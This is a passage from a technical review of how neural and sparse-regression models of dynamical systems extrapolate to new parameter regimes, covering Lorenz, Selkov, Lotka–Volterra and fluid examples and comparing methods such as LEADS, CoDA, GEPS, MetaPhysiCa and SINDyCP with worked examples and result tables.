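| y' | ρ − z | −1 | −x |
| z' | y | x | −β |

### Too many weights depend on the parameter

ρ appears in only one of the nine entries of the Lorenz Jacobian, whereas in a standard model the feature changes every weight and therefore usually every entry. Suppose one variable should always decay at a rate of 1, but a model trained between p = 5 and p = 15 has learned the eigenvalue −1 + 0.04(p − 10). The variable still decays throughout the training range, but the eigenvalue reaches zero at p = 35, where the model has a bifurcation that the real system lacks.

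Trede and colleagues prove that such errors in the Jacobian grow in proportion to p, and that the upper limit on the resulting shift in the eigenvalues grows with them. Because this is only an upper limit, false bifurcations are possible but not inevitable. The errors also exist inside the training range, where they remain after training only if they are hard to detect in the data, for example because the trajectories rarely excite the variable concerned. This is more likely when the model has surplus variables, as the Lorenz models did, with 12 variables for a system with three.

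The remedy is to add a penalty to the training loss, proportional to the sum of the absolute values in θ_v. This pushes most of these values to zero, so the feature affects few weights. The penalty excludes the shared part θ_c, because errors there do not grow with the parameter. Trede and colleagues also write θ_v as a product of two smaller matrices, which limits its rank, the number of independent directions in which features can change the weights. As they define θ_v, this limit matters only with several features, because with one feature θ_v has a single row and its rank can't exceed 1.

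### Position and growth rates move together

The nonzero fixed points of Lorenz-63 lie at x = ±√(8(ρ − 1)/3), while the Jacobian entry ρ − z is linear in ρ when z is held fixed. A single feature can't capture both if everything varies linearly with it. The positive fixed point is stable at ρ = 5, where x = 3.27, and at ρ = 15, where x = 6.11. A straight line through these values gives x = 9.81 at ρ = 28, but the true position is 8.49.

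If we instead let the feature grow like √(ρ − 1), the position is right but the Jacobian entry is wrong. If the entry matches the true value at ρ = 5 and ρ = 15, then at ρ = 28 it has the value that belongs to ρ = 23.4. Sustained chaos begins only at ρ ≈ 24.06, so a model with this error could settle on a stable point when the true system is chaotic.

A real network responds to its feature less simply, but a one-variable model shows where the restriction comes from. Let

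z' = −(1 + l)z + 2 + 3l

The resting point is at z = (2 + 3l)/(1 + l), which is 2 at l = 0 and 2.5 at l = 1. It stays below 3 however large l becomes, because the growth rate in the denominator increases along with the numerator. Trede and colleagues prove more generally that if the Jacobian of their model grows in proportion to a power of p, the model's resting point approaches a constant with ReLU-like units and grows at most logarithmically with bounded units such as tanh.

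The theorem applies to very large p. For shorter extrapolations, Trede and colleagues argue that the true and modelled positions follow different kinds of curve, so some error appears as soon as the model leaves the training range. They conclude that the reconstruction must fail, which is too strong, because a small error in position need not change the kind of attractor.

The proof also assumes that the feature makes the Jacobian grow in every direction. In the Lorenz equations, the Jacobian grows in only one entry. The position and the growth rates can then follow different laws even though ρ enters linearly. The sparsity penalty can therefore also ease this problem.

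Their own remedy is feature splitting. One feature, l_dyn, changes the weights that affect the Jacobian. Another, l_pos, changes only the constant added to the rate of change, which shifts the vector field without altering its derivatives. In the one-variable model this gives

z' = −(1 + l_dyn)z + 2 + 3l_pos

The resting point can now be anywhere for any growth rate. Adding a second feature that acts on all the weights would also let the two vary independently, but it would create more of the unwanted dependencies described above.

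### Curvature from discrete time steps

Recurrent networks have a further problem, because they learn the flow over one time step Δt. Even if the vector field is linear in p, the flow is not. For x' = −px, one step multiplies x by

e^(−pΔt) = 1 − pΔt + p²Δt²/2 − …

A model whose Jacobian is linear in its feature has no way to produce the p² term in general. Neither sparsity nor feature splitting helps, so Trede and colleagues offer a formula for how far to trust the model. If the learned Jacobian is J₀ + lJ₁ and I is the identity matrix, the reliable range consists of all l for which

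‖½(J₀ − I + lJ₁)²‖ ≤ ε

The expression estimates the second-order term from the learned weights, and the user chooses the tolerance ε. No data from the target are necessary.

Suppose a model of x' = −px with Δt = 0.1 matches the true multipliers at p = 1 and p = 2, which are 0.905 and 0.819, and extrapolates linearly in p. With ε = 0.02, the formula gives a reliable range that ends where the multiplier is 0.8, at p ≈ 2.2. The error there is only 0.001, and it reaches 0.02 at p ≈ 3.8. The formula underestimates the range because it includes the whole second-order term, part of which the straight line already accounts for. With a time step of 0.01, the range given by the formula extends to p ≈ 20.

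Trede and colleagues call this the maximum reliable range. It is an upper limit because the formula covers only one source of error and assumes that the model has learned the first-order dynamics correctly. A model with a false dependence on the parameter can fail well inside the range. In their experiments, they do not compare the range with the point at which models actually fail.

### The Selkov and Lorenz experiments

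The Selkov equations describe oscillations in the breakdown of sugar by cells:

x' = −x + ay + x²y
y' = b − ay − x²y

Trede and colleagues fixed a = 0.1 and trained on 15 values of b between 0.8 and 1.1, where every trajectory spirals into a resting point. They tested down to b = 0.3. The resting point changes stability when b² − a = (a + b²)², which gives b ≈ 0.79 and b ≈ 0.42. Between these values the system settles into a stable cycle, and below 0.42 it comes to rest again.

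The first transition lies just 0.01 below the training range, and at b = 0.8 the oscillations already die out very slowly. The second is a much harder test because its distance from the training data is greater than the width of the training range. Neural ODEs and recurrent networks with feature splitting predicted both transitions. Models with one or two ordinary features did much worse.

Feature splitting suits this system unusually well because the parameter b is a constant added to one rate of change, which is exactly what l_pos can represent. Adding the sparsity penalty did not consistently improve the results further.

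The training trajectories were deliberately short (5 time units) and recorded the approach to the resting point. Once a noise-free system is at rest, further data don't show whether it spiralled in. The forecast needs this information from the early motion, as it does for unseen basins.

The Lorenz-63 training set had 16 values of ρ between 5 and 22.5, with ten trajectories of 50 time units each, and the test values went up to 35. Of the neural ODEs, only those with the penalty matched the true dynamics beyond the onset of chaos. Recurrent networks behaved similarly. At ρ = 29, the standard version settled on a fixed point, while the version with the penalty reproduced the chaotic attractor.

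Feature splitting alone did not prevent failure on this system, and the two remedies together gave the lowest error. Judging by these two examples, a user who doesn't know which remedy a system needs would do best to apply both.

Eight of the 16 training values lie above ρ ≈ 13.92, and the starting states were spread over a wide region, so the training data probably included some temporary chaos. If so, the models had to predict that the chaos becomes permanent, which is easier than predicting chaos from data that contain none. Training only on values below 13.92 would be a stricter test.

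### What the method has to assume

Trede and colleagues write that their techniques improve extrapolation without strong structural priors or specific data requirements. They contrast these techniques with reservoir methods that need the parameter values and with a version of SINDy that needs a list of possible parameter dependencies.

Their appendix shows that they also supply the parameter values, but after training. They plot each learned feature against the known value of ρ or b, fit a curve, and read off the feature at the target value. Without the parameter values, a user could still move the feature past its training range. That might reveal that a transition is coming, but not the value of ρ at which it occurs.

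The fit also assumes that the curve is a parabola or a power law of the form a(p − b)^d + c, with d between 0.5 and 1.5. These options include the square root that describes the Lorenz positions. Cross-validation chooses between the curves using only held-out values from the training range, and curves that fit equally well there can diverge outside it.

The main assumption is that the parameter enters the equations linearly, so that x' = f₀(x) + p·f₁(x), and affects few parts of the Jacobian. A nonlinear dependence is acceptable if the parameter appears in the same form everywhere. In the food chain, for instance, K appears only as 1/K, so 1/K can serve as the parameter. The earlier example x' = px − x³ could be solved from two training values because it is linear in p.

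This prior is weaker than a library of terms, because the user needn't know f₀, f₁ or which entries of the Jacobian change. It is plausible for many systems, including most models in chemistry and population ecology. But it is still a structural prior, and the extrapolation depends on it. Trede and colleagues acknowledge that some systems violate it. If p and p² appear in separate terms, for example, the model needs a feature for each, and the extra freedom can again lead it to predict bifurcations that do not exist.

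## Training on several environments and adapting to a new one

Trede and colleagues extrapolate a learned feature because they assume that no trajectories from the target are available. Often some are available, even if only a short recording from a new patient or a test run of a new machine. The methods in this section train on several environments and then use the target data to adjust a small part of the model.

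### A shared part and a specific part

A common test system is the Lotka–Volterra model of u prey and v predators:

u' = αu − βuv
v' = δuv − γv

Prey multiply at rate α and predators die at rate γ. The coefficients β and δ set how fast predators eat prey and how much they gain from it. Each environment has its own coefficient values.

Suppose we have one trajectory from each of ten environments. A single model trained on all of them predicts one rate of change for each state, although the true rate differs between environments, so it learns a compromise between the true rates. Training a separate model for each environment avoids this, but each model then learns from only one trajectory.

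Yin, Ayed and colleagues (2021), in *LEADS*, write the vector field of environment e as f(x) + gₑ(x), where all environments share f and each has its own gₑ. Training minimises

Σₑ [ Σ ‖x' − f(x) − gₑ(x)‖² + Ω(gₑ)/λ ]

The inner sum runs over the data from environment e. Without the penalty Ω, f could be zero and each gₑ could model all of the dynamics in its environment, which would amount to training separate models. Ω penalises large or steep gₑ, so that the shared function f captures as much of the dynamics as possible. λ sets the weight of the penalty.

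Yin and colleagues prove that if Ω is strictly convex, as the squared size of gₑ is, only one split minimises the penalty. This split need not correspond to separate physical processes. For example, if three environments have β = 0.5, 0.75 and 1 and Ω is the squared size, f is the average field, with β = 0.75. The environment-specific parts of the prey equation are then +0.25uv, 0 and −0.25uv, and adding a fourth environment would change them all.

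With one trajectory of 20 points from each of ten Lotka–Volterra environments, the mean squared error on new trajectories was 0.51 for the single model, 0.0080 for separate models and 0.0012 for LEADS. Without the penalty, LEADS had an error of 0.0031.

To adapt to a new environment, Yin and colleagues kept f fixed and trained a new gₑ on one trajectory from it. The resulting model soon had a lower error than the best one trained from scratch on the same trajectory. The shared part, f, could not predict any of the new environments alone.

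They also prove a bound on how much target data this takes. The amount depends on how varied the functions gₑ can be, and no longer on the complexity of f. But the bound limits only the gap between a model's error on the target data and its error on further data drawn in the same way. If no allowed gₑ fits the target, both errors will be high.

### Shrinking the specific part

A whole function is a lot to learn from one trajectory. CoDA, which Kirchmeyer and colleagues introduced in 2022, instead shifts the weights of a single network:

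θₑ = θ + Wcₑ

All environments share θ and W, and each has its own context vector cₑ. To adapt the model to a new environment, the user freezes θ and W and fits only cₑ. Trede and colleagues use this form for their feature, with a single number in cₑ.

W needs one entry for every combination of a network weight and a context number. For a layer with 64 inputs, 64 outputs and a context vector of eight numbers, that makes 32,768 entries. Kassaï Koupaï, Mifsut Benet and colleagues (2024), in *GEPS*, reduce this by changing the layer's weight matrix M as follows:

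Mₑ = M + A diag(cₑ) B

Here diag(cₑ) is a matrix with the context numbers on its diagonal. A is 64 × 8 and B is 8 × 64, so together they have 1,024 entries. Each context number controls how much of one fixed pattern the model adds to the weights. On a family of equations with four varying coefficients, GEPS had 4 million parameters and CoDA had 35 million. After adapting to new environments with one trajectory each, GEPS had about half the error of CoDA.

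Adjusting every weight usually works poorly when target data are scarce. In *Generalizing to New Dynamical Systems via Frequency Domain Adaptation*, Qin, Yan and Li (2025) fine-tuned all the weights of an ordinary model, trained on pooled data, on one trajectory from the target system. In three of four systems, this worsened its forecasts of other trajectories from the target. For a two-dimensional fluid, the root mean squared error rose from 0.059 to 0.175.

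DyAd (2022) requires no fitting at the target because a second network infers the context from observed states. In *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) consider DyAd potentially impractical because its training also requires quantities derived from the physics. Some large pretrained models likewise take target observations as input without changing their weights.

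### What a few target trajectories can determine

Suppose training has varied only β and δ, with α = γ = 0.5 throughout, and the model has learned this family perfectly. Its context vector then needs two numbers. If we observe the target at a state (u, v) and measure the rates of change there, we can solve for both:

β = (α − u'/u)/v
δ = (γ + v'/v)/u

For example, at u = 2 and v = 1 we might measure u' = −0.25 and v' = 1.75, which gives β = 0.625 and δ = 1.125. The model can then predict the target at every other state, because the shared part supplies everything else. With noisy data we would need more observations, but only to average out the noise.

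Now let the target have α = 0.7, β = 0.8 and γ = δ = 0.5. At the same state, u' = −0.2. The model still uses α = 0.5, so fitting this measurement exactly gives β = 0.6. When the predators have declined to v = 0.25, the prey's true growth rate per head is 0.7 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.5, but the model predicts 0.35. More target data would reveal the error, but no choice of β and δ can remove it.

A new term can cause a worse failure. If food for the prey is limited, the prey equation gains a term −κu², and the populations settle at a stable point instead of cycling forever. When κ is small, a short target trajectory barely shows the difference, so a model trained only on systems that cycle forever would fit the trajectory well but predict the wrong kind of long-term behaviour.

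A context vector therefore works when the target differs from the training environments in the same ways that those environments differ from one another. Making the vector longer doesn't help by itself, because the model has to learn from the training environments what each number does.

### Adapting frequencies and generating weights

Qin and colleagues apply the context vector to a Fourier neural operator. A learned filter sets how much the operator's weights for each frequency are shared across environments and how much they depend on the context. Adapting their model, FNSDA, to a Lotka–Volterra target changes only 88 parameters.

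FNSDA, CoDA and LEADS were trained on nine combinations of β and δ between 0.5 and 1, and tested on four combinations of 0.625 and 1.125. After adaptation to one full target trajectory, the root mean squared error on other target trajectories was 0.037 for FNSDA, 0.047 for CoDA and 0.70 for LEADS. On the fluid, CoDA had a lower error than FNSDA, at 0.028 against 0.036. LEADS did better in its original tests, so the ranking of these methods seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

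Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Adaptation of Dynamics to Environmental Shifts via Weight-space Diffusion*, generate a complete set of weights for each target. Their method, DynaDiff, has four steps:

1. Train one network on all the training environments, then fine-tune many copies of it on individual environments.
2. Compress the weights of these copies, and check that the decompressed networks give nearly the same outputs as the originals.
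3. Train a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators, to produce compressed weights from features of a short observation, such as its energy and frequency content.
4. For a new environment, supply ten observed frames and use the generated network for the forecast.

DynaDiff needs no training on the target, but it requires extensive preparation. For a flow past a cylinder, Li and colleagues used 96 training environments and made 100 copies for each. DynaDiff's error was 0.065 in 400 new environments, almost as low as the 0.063 in the training environments. In the new environments, the error was 0.082 for GEPS, 0.159 for a network without adaptation and 0.038 for networks trained separately on each environment. All 496 environments come from one grid of Reynolds numbers and obstacle sizes, so this is probably mostly a test of interpolation.

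### When the environment labels are missing

LEADS and CoDA need to know which training trajectories come from the same environment. Large public data sets often lose this information, and field researchers may never have recorded the temperature or rainfall that distinguished one environment from another. Liu and colleagues therefore infer the labels with a method called DynaInfer:

1. Choose a number of environments and give each a randomly initialised model. The models have a common shared part.
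2. Assign each trajectory to the model that predicts it with the smallest error.
3. Retrain the shared and specific parts with these labels.
4. Repeat the last two steps.

This resembles k-means clustering, with models in place of cluster centres. The loss cannot rise between rounds if each retraining finds the best fit, but the procedure can stop at a grouping that is not the best overall.

Liu and colleagues tested it on nine Lotka–Volterra environments with four trajectories each, then adapted the trained models to two new environments. The table gives the mean squared error on new trajectories, in units of 0.0001, for LEADS and for one of two versions of CoDA.

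| Labels during training | LEADS, trained environments | CoDA, trained environments | LEADS, new environments | CoDA, new environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All trajectories pooled | 741 | 740 | 416 | 401 |
| A separate label for each trajectory | 4.9 | 9.1 | 23 | 17 |
| Inferred by DynaInfer | 0.79 | 1.8 | 5.8 | 0.84 |
| True labels | 0.70 | 0.32 | 17 | 0.59 |

In the trained environments, pooling made LEADS's error about a thousand times higher than with true labels, while inferred labels were nearly as good as true ones. CoDA's error was about six times higher with inferred labels than with true ones, and it varied so much between runs that some runs may have ended with a wrong grouping. In the new environments, LEADS had a lower error with inferred labels than with true ones, but its error with true labels varied too much between runs for the difference to be meaningful.

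These labels were easy to infer. After training, each trajectory had an error below 0.00003 under its own environment's model and at least 0.01 under every other model. Noisy data or more similar environments would make the task harder. Assuming the wrong number of environments also raises the error, especially if the number is too low. With LEADS, assuming eight environments instead of nine raised the error 15-fold, while assuming ten tripled it.

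In the adaptation test, Liu and colleagues used four labelled trajectories from each new environment to fit the environment-specific part of the models. The test measures how useful the shared part is after training with inferred labels. It does not show that DynaInfer can adapt without target data.

It also happens to test the problem from the worked example. All nine training environments had α = γ = 0.5, and only β and δ varied. If we measure the prey as U = δu and the predators as V = βv, the equations become

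U' = αU − UV
V' = UV − γV

β and δ have disappeared, so the nine environments were a single system in different units. The new environments had α = 0.7 and 0.6, which no change of units can imitate. Small cycles last 2π/√(αγ), or 12.6 time units in training and 10.6 at α = 0.7.

With true labels, CoDA's squared error stayed low in the new environments, but its average percentage error rose from 1.3% to 10.2%. For LEADS, whose environment-specific part is a whole function, the percentage error rose only from 1.8% to 3.2%. One possible explanation is that CoDA's context vector had mainly learned to change β and δ. When predators are scarce, the prey grow at a rate close to α whatever the value of β, so a wrong α matters most then. Errors when populations are small add little to the squared error but a lot to the percentage error. The evidence is mixed, because LEADS had a higher squared error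 than CoDA.

The forecasts in this test lasted only ten time units, less than one cycle in any environment, so they provide little evidence about long-term behaviour. Liu and colleagues list the field's reliance on squared error as a weakness for chaotic systems, and suggest the sliced Wasserstein distance for future work.

### More target data

More target data should reduce the error until the context vector is accurate, but the error should stop falling early if the vector can't represent the target. Kassaï Koupaï and colleagues varied the number of target trajectories for Kolmogorov flow, a two-dimensional turbulent flow driven by a force. The targets had new forcing patterns and a larger domain. The table shows the relative error after adaptation.

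| Target trajectories | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoDA, context vector only | 0.623 | 0.622 | 0.622 | 0.620 |
| GEPS, context vector only | 0.522 | 0.522 | 0.521 | 0.520 |
| GEPS, matrices A and B adapted | 0.450 | 0.423 | 0.397 | 0.364 |

Using 16 trajectories instead of one made almost no difference when only the context vector could change. Kassaï Koupaï and colleagues attribute the poor results to the complex dynamics and the variety of behaviour within each environment, and conclude that one trajectory is too little. But 16 trajectories would have eased a shortage of data, so the lack of improvement suggests another limit. Adapting the matrices lets the model learn new patterns of weight changes, and the extra data then help, although an error of 0.364 is still high.

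A user can run the same check on a new target by adapting the model to one trajectory, then to several, and comparing the errors on trajectories used in neither adaptation. If the error stays high with more trajectories, this suggests that the target lies outside the family the model has learned.

The length of the target trajectory matters too. In a second test, Qin and colleagues gave their models only the first 5 time units of each Lotka–Volterra trajectory and had them predict the next 15. CoDA's error was 0.30 and FNSDA's was 0.34, about nine times as high as when FNSDA was adapted to a full 20-unit trajectory. Five time units cover less than half a cycle, so the data given to the models may have lacked some phases of it. But the two tests also measure error over different time spans, so the shorter recording may not explain the whole increase.

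### Distance from the training range

The main GEPS experiments used one target trajectory for each new environment, and the targets differed from the training environments in several ways:

| System | What was new in the target | Relative error, trained environments | Relative error, new environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray–Scott (chemical patterns) | Both reaction coefficients outside their training range | 0.022 | 0.019 |
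| Burgers | Viscosity up to ten times lower or twice as high, and a new shape of forcing | 0.0026 | 0.053 |
| Pendulum | Damping and driving at the same time, with some new coefficients | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Kolmogorov flow | New shapes of forcing and a larger domain | 0.29 | 0.51 |

The Gray–Scott system was the only one whose targets differed just in the coefficients that training had varied. Its average error did not rise, although the results were widely scattered. In Burgers' equation, the average error rose 20-fold. This pattern agrees with the Lotka–Volterra example, in which the kind of change matters more than its size. But the systems differ in many other ways, and no experiment here varied only the size of the change, so the table cannot separate the effects of kind and size.

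Errors can also rise inside the training range. In the comparison on equations with four varying coefficients, the ten new environments came from the same ranges as the 1,200 training environments, though the paper calls them out-of-distribution. GEPS's error was 11 times as high in the new environments as in the training ones, and CoDA's was twice as high.

Qin and colleagues tested methods on Lotka–Volterra targets with parameters inside and outside the training range. Most methods did worse outside it, while FNSDA's error stayed low. This is a mild form of extrapolation because β and δ only set the units of the populations, so the targets outside the range had larger or smaller populations but the same cycles as the training environments.

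### Is adaptation a form of generalisation?

Göring and colleagues object that most methods for generalising across environments assume knowledge of the target and would fail without it. Liu and colleagues repeat this criticism, although their own adaptation test relies on target data. By this standard, adaptation is closer to transfer learning than to predicting an unseen regime. In transfer learning, a model trained on one task is the starting point for learning another.

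The objection describes the methods correctly. When Yin and colleagues used the shared part without a target trajectory, it failed in every new environment. The methods combine two forms of prior knowledge about the target, its trajectories and the assumption that it belongs to the same family as the training environments. The trajectories identify which member of the family the target is, and the family then determines the dynamics at states the trajectories do not visit.

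Small amounts of target data are often easy to obtain. Yin and colleagues give the example of heart models, whose parameters have to be fitted to each patient. A short recording would be too little to train a new model but may be enough to fit a few numbers. Unlike most other prior knowledge, target data also let the user test the adapted model, by holding back part of the recording and checking whether the model predicts it.

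This reply does not help when the target is a state that people want to avoid or a machine that nobody has built. For example, data from a collapsed ecosystem come too late to predict its collapse. Without target trajectories, the user has to extrapolate the context, as Trede and colleagues do, or supply knowledge about the equations.

Data from the target environment sometimes miss the regime of interest. For example, a model can be adapted to a patient using a recording of their healthy brain activity, but predicting when a seizure will start still means predicting a regime that the recording does not contain. Recordings of other patients' seizures would help only if the differences between patients that show up in healthy activity also determine how their seizures begin.

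## Building physical knowledge into the model

Even when nobody can record the target, a user may know something about its equations. The kinds of knowledge below are listed roughly from strongest to weakest, where stronger knowledge rules out more of the vector fields the target could have. Several of the methods that use this knowledge also need observations from the target.

### A complete equation

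The most a user can know is the target's full equation with all its coefficients. A physics-informed neural network takes a time and a place as input and returns the solution there, for example the velocity of a fluid. Training minimises a weighted sum of three errors, which *Manifold-Orthogonal Dual-spectrum Extrapolation for Parameterized Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) writes as

L = w₁L_PDE + w₂L_IC + w₃L_BC

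L_PDE is the average squared residual, where the residual is the difference between the two sides of the equation when we insert the network's output. The other two terms measure how much the output violates the initial and boundary conditions. For x' = px − x³ at p = 4, the residual of a candidate x(t) is x' − 4x + x³. This is zero at all times only for a true solution, so training needs no trajectory at p = 4.

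A network trained only in this way is closer to a numerical solver than to a surrogate, because it learns nothing from trajectories. Researchers often train a surrogate first and then fine-tune it on the target's equation. *Physics-Informed Neural Operator for Learning Partial Differential Equations* (2021) did this for a two-dimensional flow with a Reynolds number (speed times length divided by viscosity) of 500. The final error was 0.049 without a surrogate and between 0.032 and 0.048 with surrogates trained at Reynolds numbers from 100 to 500. The surrogate trained at 100 led to a lower error than the one trained at the target value of 500. This suggests that the equation supplied most of the information about the target and that the surrogate mainly made training easier.

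Large pretrained models can also learn from an equation. *Physics-informed fine-tuning of foundation models for partial differential equations* (2026) reports that they can learn unseen families of equations without target data, about as accurately as when they are fine-tuned on data.

An equation can have several solutions, however, and a small residual does not show that the network has found the right one. Mousavi, Kadeethum and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Physics from an Imperfect Ancestor*, give an example from the steady Allen–Cahn equation:

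∇²u + λ(u − u³) = 0

The field u = 0 solves the equation for every λ. At the target, λ = 12.5, a plain physics-informed network settled on this solution in every run, with a relative error of 1. If the field could change over time, zero would be an unstable resting point here, like the ridge between the Duffing valleys, and a real system would leave it. But training only checks whether the field satisfies the equation and does not follow the dynamics.

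Mousavi and colleagues use a surrogate to choose the solution:

1. Train a neural operator at λ between 35 and 80, and freeze the spatial patterns from which it builds its solutions.
2. Extrapolate the coefficients of these patterns to the target with low-degree polynomials, and use the equation to make limited corrections.
3. Train a new network on the target's equation, at first also pulling it towards the extrapolated field. The pull fades to zero before training ends.

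The extrapolated field was poor, with an error of 0.78, partly because the true solution grows like the square root of the distance from a bifurcation, which a polynomial can't reproduce. It still led the new network to the right solution, with a final error of 0.004. For steady flow in a box with a moving lid, the operator's training data covered Reynolds numbers from 100 to 800, and the target was 3,200. The error was 0.53 after extrapolation and 0.066 after training on the equation, compared with 0.98 for a plain physics-informed network.

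This approach assumes that the solution continues smoothly from the training range to the target. If there is another bifurcation in between, it could lead to the wrong solution. A mistake in the equation is even harder to notice. If the true p is 4 and the user enters 5, the network will place the stable points at ±2.24 instead of ±2, and the residual will be just as small.

### An equation with a missing part

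Often a user knows only some terms of the equation, and a hybrid model learns the rest. For a pendulum with unknown friction, it could be

θ' = ω
ω' = −α² sin θ + f(ω)

Here θ is the angle from the hanging position, ω the angular speed, α a parameter for the pull of gravity, and f the network that models friction. The gravity term is right at every angle, but f is reliable only at speeds that occur in training. Without friction, a pendulum released at 90° reaches a top speed of 1.41α, and one released almost upright reaches nearly 2α. If training covers releases up to 90° with α up to 2, the highest speed is about 2.8. A target with α = 3 and an almost upright release reaches nearly 6, so the network has to extrapolate friction to about twice the highest training speed.

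Mouli, Alam and Ribeiro (2024) ran a test of this kind in *METAPHYSICA* on a pendulum, a predator–prey system and an epidemic. Each training set had 1,000 trajectories. All target parameters lay above their training ranges. The targets also had new starting states, with the pendulum almost upright, a tenth as many prey, and ten times as many people who could catch the disease. The models received the first third of each target trajectory, or the first tenth for the epidemic, and predicted the rest. The table gives the error divided by the standard deviation of the true values, so always predicting the mean would score 1.

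| Model and conditions | Pendulum | Predators and prey | Epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE, as in training | 0.083 | 0.193 | 0.005 |
| Neural ODE, target | 0.717 | 0.969 | 1.073 |
| Hybrid, as in training | 0.097 | 0.421 | 0.151 |
| Hybrid, target | 1.159 | 1.281 | 0.898 |
| MetaPhysiCa, as in training | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.009 |
| MetaPhysiCa, target | 0.181 | 0.434 | 0.100 |

The hybrid, a 2021 method called APHYNITY, did little better than the neural ODE on the epidemic and worse on the other two systems. Mouli and colleagues attribute this to the fact that both of its networks have to extrapolate. One network infers the physical parameters from the start of the trajectory, and the other supplies the missing terms.

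Two of the systems were hard tests for hybrid models because the known part of the equations left out so much. The predator-prey equations had no interaction between the species, and the disease equations treated the disease as non-infectious. The pendulum is better evidence against hybrids, since its equations lacked only friction and the hybrid still failed.

The results are also weaker evidence about shifted parameters than they seem, because the neural ODE's errors were already 0.591, 1.056 and 1.139 when only the starting states changed. SINDy failed with an error instead of producing a forecast on most of these tests, but it had to fit each target from the short observed part alone, without the 1,000 training trajectories.

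### A list of terms shared by all environments

Mouli and colleagues' method, MetaPhysiCa, replaces the networks with a list of candidate terms, as in SINDy. It assumes that the same terms influence the same variables in every environment and that only their coefficients differ. The method selects one set of terms for all training trajectories, with separate coefficients for each. Mouli and colleagues describe this search as causal discovery. At the target, the method keeps the terms and fits the coefficients to the observed start of the new trajectory.

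The selection uses one penalty that favours few terms and another that favours similar errors on all trajectories. The second penalty matters when a term is rare in the training data. In one experiment, only 1% of the training pendulums had friction, while half of the targets did. The method left friction out without the second penalty but included it with the penalty, which reduced the target error from 0.829 to 0.034. The penalty made no difference in the pendulum and predator–prey tests where only the starting states were new.

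The method depends on having the right functions in its list. Without sines and cosines, it approximated the pendulum's sin θ by a combination of θ and θ³, and the error in the hardest test rose from 0.181 to 0.468. The first two terms of the series for sin θ, θ − θ³/6, illustrate the problem. They are fairly accurate at 90°, where they give 0.92 instead of 1, but near the upright position, at θ = 3.09 radians, they give −1.83 instead of 0.05. Fitting the coefficients to the target reduces this error, but a combination of θ and θ³ still can't match the shape of sin θ.

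The epidemic example shows why the coefficients have to be fitted again. People recover at a rate γI, where I is the number infected, but the method found a combination of SI, I² and RI, where S is the number susceptible and R the number recovered. The two forms are equivalent within one run because the total population N = S + I + R is constant, so γI equals (γ/N)(SI + I² + RI). But N was about eight times larger in the targets, so the coefficients from training would have made recovery about eight times too fast.

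### Terms that depend on a control parameter

If nobody has observed the target at all, its coefficients have to come from the value of the control parameter. SINDy with control parameters (SINDyCP), which Nicolaou, Huo and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Data-driven discovery and extrapolation of parameterized pattern-forming dynamics*, therefore uses two lists. One contains functions of the state and the other functions of the parameter, and the candidates are all products of the two. For x' = px − x³, the lists x, x², x³ and 1, p give six candidates:

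x, px, x², px², x³, px³

All six are linear in p or independent of it, so exact data at two values of p are again enough.

The second list also determines how many parameter settings the user needs. A coefficient that is linear in two parameters has three unknown numbers. In line with this, Nicolaou and colleagues needed at least three trajectories to identify a two-parameter equation for wave patterns.

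SINDyCP also recovered the Lorenz equations from five trajectories with ρ between 27.6 and 28.3 and varying σ and β. Data at a single ρ would not have been enough, but this small spread and the assumption of linearity gave equations that hold at every ρ. Extrapolating this far from noisy data would be risky, because an error in the effect of ρ across the sampled range of 0.7 grows more than tenfold by ρ = 20.

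The most ambitious test used the Swift–Hohenberg equation, a model of pattern formation along a line:

u' = (d − 1)u − 2u_xx − u_xxxx + eu³ − fu⁵

The subscripts denote derivatives with respect to position. The experimenter controls only ε, and d, e and f depend on ε through quadratic formulas that SINDyCP had to find. Nicolaou and colleagues trained it on three noisy trajectories with ε between 1 and 3, and the pattern died out in all three. Without any observations from the target, ε = 0, the resulting model correctly produced localised states there, which are patches of pattern surrounded by u = 0. These states did not occur in the training data, yet the model also closely reproduced their bifurcations.

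This depended on assuming that the formulas were quadratic. A quadratic has three coefficients, so three training values determine it and leave none to check it with. As in the earlier example with three training values, a cubic formula could fit the same data and give completely different behaviour at ε = 0. Nicolaou and colleagues stress that experiments have to confirm such predictions.

Even the right lists are of little use if the data don't reveal the relevant terms. In a model of an oscillating chemical reaction, Nicolaou and colleagues trained at six concentrations C between 0.826 and 0.866, where the reaction always comes to rest. They fitted a linear model, in which disturbances grow at the rate

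(0.402 − 0.513C)/2

This is negative in the training range and reaches zero at C = 0.784, close to the true bifurcation at 0.787. Below that value the model was poor, because oscillations in a linear model grow without limit while the true ones level off. More sophisticated fits didn't solve the problem, because the reaction came to rest too quickly to reveal the nonlinear terms. *Multi-objective SINDy for parameterized model discovery from single transient trajectory data* (2024) addresses this by balancing measurements on the attractor with measurements away from it.

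### Effects that add

Two methods from 2026 no longer require the user to write a list of terms. Both read the start of the target trajectory, as MetaPhysiCa does. The first is the operator splitting of Serrano and colleagues, which did well on a combination of advection and diffusion. It assumes that the target's rate of change is a sum of effects that the model has already learned:

1. A pretrained network converts each training trajectory into a small operator that gives a rate of change. A selection of these operators forms a dictionary.
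2. The search tests each operator on 16 snapshots of the target and keeps the best few.
3. It adds a second operator to each of these, keeps the best combinations, and continues until the improvement is small or a combination has five operators.
4. The forecast applies the chosen operators in turn, one short step at a time.

The last step, applying the processes in turn, is a standard numerical technique. Real processes act simultaneously, so this causes an error in each time step, generally proportional to the square of the step length. If the first process acts for half a time step before the second and half a time step after it, the error is proportional to the cube of the step length.

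A model can also extrapolate a coefficient by adding operators. The training speeds for advection went up to 1, but operators with speeds of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8 add up to 2.5. For diffusion coefficients up to three times the training maximum, the error was 0.002, compared with 0.166 for a Fourier neural operator. GEPS, the adaptation method from the previous section, diverged on the advection and diffusion targets outside the training range when its fitting continued for 2,000 steps. But a sum of five operators can't exceed a speed of 5, and because all training speeds were positive, no sum can represent even a slow flow in the opposite direction.

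Serrano and colleagues also tested what happens when the target contains an effect that is not in the dictionary. They added a nonlinear term εu·u_x to advection at speed 0.5 with a diffusion coefficient of 0.3:

| Size of the extra term, ε | Forecast error | Estimated speed | Estimated diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.055 | 0.495 | 0.316 |
| 0.1 | 0.089 | 0.511 | 0.279 |
| 0.25 | 0.184 | 0.502 | 0.276 |
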